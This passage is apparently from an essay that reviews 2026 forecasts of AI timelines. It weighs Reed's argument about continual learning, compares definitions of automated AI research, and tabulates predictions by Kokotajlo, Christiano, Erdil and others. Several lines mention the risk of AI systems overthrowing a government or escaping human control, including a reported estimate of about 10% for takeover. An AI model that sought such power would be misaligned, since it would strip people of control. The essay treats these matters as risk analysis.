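Reed anticipated this reply and doubted that automated researchers could develop such a learner in isolation. Reed argued that to tell which of two learning algorithms is better, they would need to test them on a varied set of real problems, like those that shaped human learning. This is the weakest part of the argument. People can learn to use invoices and spreadsheets even though human learning evolved before either existed, so a way of learning can work on problems very unlike the ones that shaped it. Unfamiliar video games and scientific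 puzzles might be varied enough to select a good learner, but nobody has shown that they are, and our ancestors faced a much richer world than any game.

Reed also makes an analogy with Twilight Imperium, a twelve-hour or so board game for which Reed prepares for weeks. The plan always fails within minutes, and Reed expects a superintelligence fresh from a data centre to do as badly. But a fast learner might lose the first game and win the fifth. If thousands of copies could play at once and pool their lessons, they might gain the equivalent of a lifetime's experience in a week.

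Pooling helps less when the result takes a long time to appear. A thousand copies can each manage a small shop for a month, but they can't find out in that month whether a five-year investment was wise or whether a drug prevents Alzheimer's disease for a decade. So Reed's argument gives good reason to expect an AI to need some time in the real world, and perhaps a long time in certain fields. It doesn't show that the AI would need as long as a person, or that it would have to spread through the whole economy first.

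The two positions also overlap less than they seem to. Reed's examples include curing Alzheimer's and managing a very large company, while Christiano is concerned with whether people could compete with or control the system. An AI that is very good at software and planning might be very hard to control before it could run a hospital.

Some of the disagreement is about who notices an AI's weaknesses. Reed describes how Mechanize, a company that builds practice environments, has one engineer spend a week fixing one observed failure in a leading model. Automated engineers could cut that to an hour. But somebody has to observe the failure first, and for a model meant to handle insurance claims, that may have to happen at an insurer.

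### Current forecasts

AI timelines have shortened since October, but they refer to different events. Cotra (2026) warns in *Six milestones for AI automation* that changing the definition of powerful AI can easily double or triple the median timeline of someone who expects it within a few years.

Two definitions of automated AI research show how this happens. Cotra counts research as fully automated when dismissing all of the leading company's technical staff would slow its progress on relevant benchmarks by less than 25%. The AI Futures Project, Kokotajlo's research group, says a company has a Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) roughly when it would rather rely entirely on its automated researchers than on a team of the world's best human researchers with no AI.

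Suppose the best human team could make one unit of progress a month without AI, the AIs could make two without people, and together they make ten. The company has a SAR, because its AIs alone make more progress than the human team alone. But dismissing its staff would slow progress by 80%, so it is still far from Cotra's milestone. The staff might be supplying judgement about large training runs that agents haven't yet learned. A SAR could therefore arrive while research still benefited greatly from human experience.

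These are some of the forecasts from the last three months of debate:

| Who and when | Event | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Schulman, September 2026 | AI beats top human experts at all mental work that people can do on a computer | Perhaps 3 to 4 years |
| AI Futures Project, November 10 | SAR | Likely during 2027 |
| | AI that can automate all white-collar work | 35% to 65% before 2028 |
| Patel, November 13 | AI as good as the best humans at AI research | A couple of years, possibly a couple of months |
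| | AI at least as good as the best experts in every field | By 2030, plausibly in 2027 |
| Christiano, November 16 | Superintelligence | About one in three within a year |
| Mowshowitz, November 18 | SAR | Somewhat under 50% during 2027 |
| Kokotajlo, November 27 | Full automation of the AI research process | Slightly more likely than not during 2027 |
| Erdil, November 27 | An intelligence explosion that makes AI more competent than any human expert | 10% to 20% over three years |
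| | Full automation | Median 2040 |

The AI Futures Project and Christiano assume that companies don't deliberately slow down.

**The AI Futures Project.** *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) came out five days after METR's assessment of Anthropic and was influenced by it more than by anything else. The group concluded from METR's figures that progress was 1.7 times as fast as it would have been without AI. Less than three months earlier, even the group's most aggressive model-based forecast had put the chance of such a large speed-up by November at less than 4%.

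Lifland and colleagues used several methods to predict when a SAR would arrive:

- Extending the recent trend in AI's "research taste", meaning its judgement about which experiments are worth running, gives July or September 2027.
- Extending the trend in how much of Anthropic's research AI automates gives late 2027.
- Extending researchers' own estimates of how much AI increases their output gives mid-2028.
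- The group's existing model simulates many possible futures. The median is February 2027 if the group keeps only those that match the November speed-up, and later if they must also match a smaller speed-up of 1.2 times in May.

Continual learning isn't among the quantities the group extrapolates, but its forecast based on research taste still depends on an assumption about it. People acquire much of their research taste through experience, while the method assumes that AI's taste will keep improving through better training at about the recent rate. If judgement about full-sized runs depends on experience that training can't supply, the trend should slow before AI reaches the level of the best researchers.

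Keeping only the simulated futures that match one measurement also makes the result sensitive to errors in that measurement. METR wouldn't have been surprised if Anthropic's overall progress had sped up by as little as 1.3 times or as much as 3 times. If the true figure is near the bottom of that range, the group has discarded many of its most realistic futures and kept the fast ones.

The second milestone in the group's forecast is Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI), meaning AI that is better than top human experts at virtually all tasks. The group gives it roughly even odds of arriving before 2028. A TED-AI would presumably have to learn a new job about as well as Patel's 2032 standard requires, or already know so much that it didn't need to.

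On September 30, in *Senate Testimony Sept 2026*, Kokotajlo (2026) gave about a 50% chance that companies would automate the whole research process by the end of 2028. By late November, he thought this was slightly more likely than not to happen during 2027. He also gave a more than 50% chance that AI would be more competent than any human expert before 2029.

Continual learning does matter to his reasoning, as a problem he expects automated researchers to solve. In the debate with Erdil, he predicted that limitations such as needing too much data would "melt away relatively quickly" as research accelerated, leaving AIs that learn fast from all sorts of experience. He expects roughly what Patel now expects, but sooner.

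Christiano sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation, though he was speaking as a private citizen. His one-in-three estimate refers to systems that are much better than people at almost everything and powerful enough to overthrow a government. His main short-term worry, quoted in *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* (Mowshowitz, 2026), is that AI development is becoming more automated and that this rapidly increases the amount and quality of the work going into it, a reason that does not involve continual learning.

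Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*, reports that he was also influenced by recent evidence from METR and by hundreds of mathematical results that OpenAI's and Anthropic's systems produced in about a month. He wants companies to stop improving their training algorithms until they can prevent theft, which he thinks could take 6 to 12 months. If they stopped, his forecast would no longer apply.

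**Patel and Mowshowitz.** The dates in Patel's November 13 essay depend on automated research fitting many years of progress into one, and he no longer expects automated research to come only after continual learning. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, thinks some people are overreacting by treating superintelligence in 2027 as the baseline. He would still be surprised if nothing close to a SAR existed by the end of 2028, unless companies or governments slowed things down. He expects a SAR to lead quickly to a TED-AI, so he too assumes that any learning ability the SAR lacks won't delay the TED-AI for long.

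Erdil has the longest forecast in the table. When Patel asked why he thought extreme superintelligence was unlikely to come soon, Erdil said it depended on how much one believed in a software-only explosion. He didn't think there was enough evidence to be confident that better AIs could keep the feedback loop going with the same chips and data. His forecast isn't based on Patel's 2025 argument.

If the loop fizzles out, progress has to come from more chips and more real-world data, which take years to accumulate. Erdil's median of 2040 is for "full automation", a term that Patel's summary of the debate doesn't define. If it includes physical work, it would come much later than a TED-AI, and part of the 13-year gap between Erdil and the AI Futures Project comes from the definition. They disagree less about the next three years, and Erdil and Kokotajlo agreed that a plan is needed even at Erdil's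 lower probability.

Erdil also predicts that by the end of 2027, AI will be able to beat any video game on Steam, a large online games store, and control robots that fold laundry at roughly human speed. The games would partly test fast learning, since Steam sells many that few people have written about. But an AI could pass even if it needed 10,000 attempts at each game, while a person usually understands a new game within an hour.
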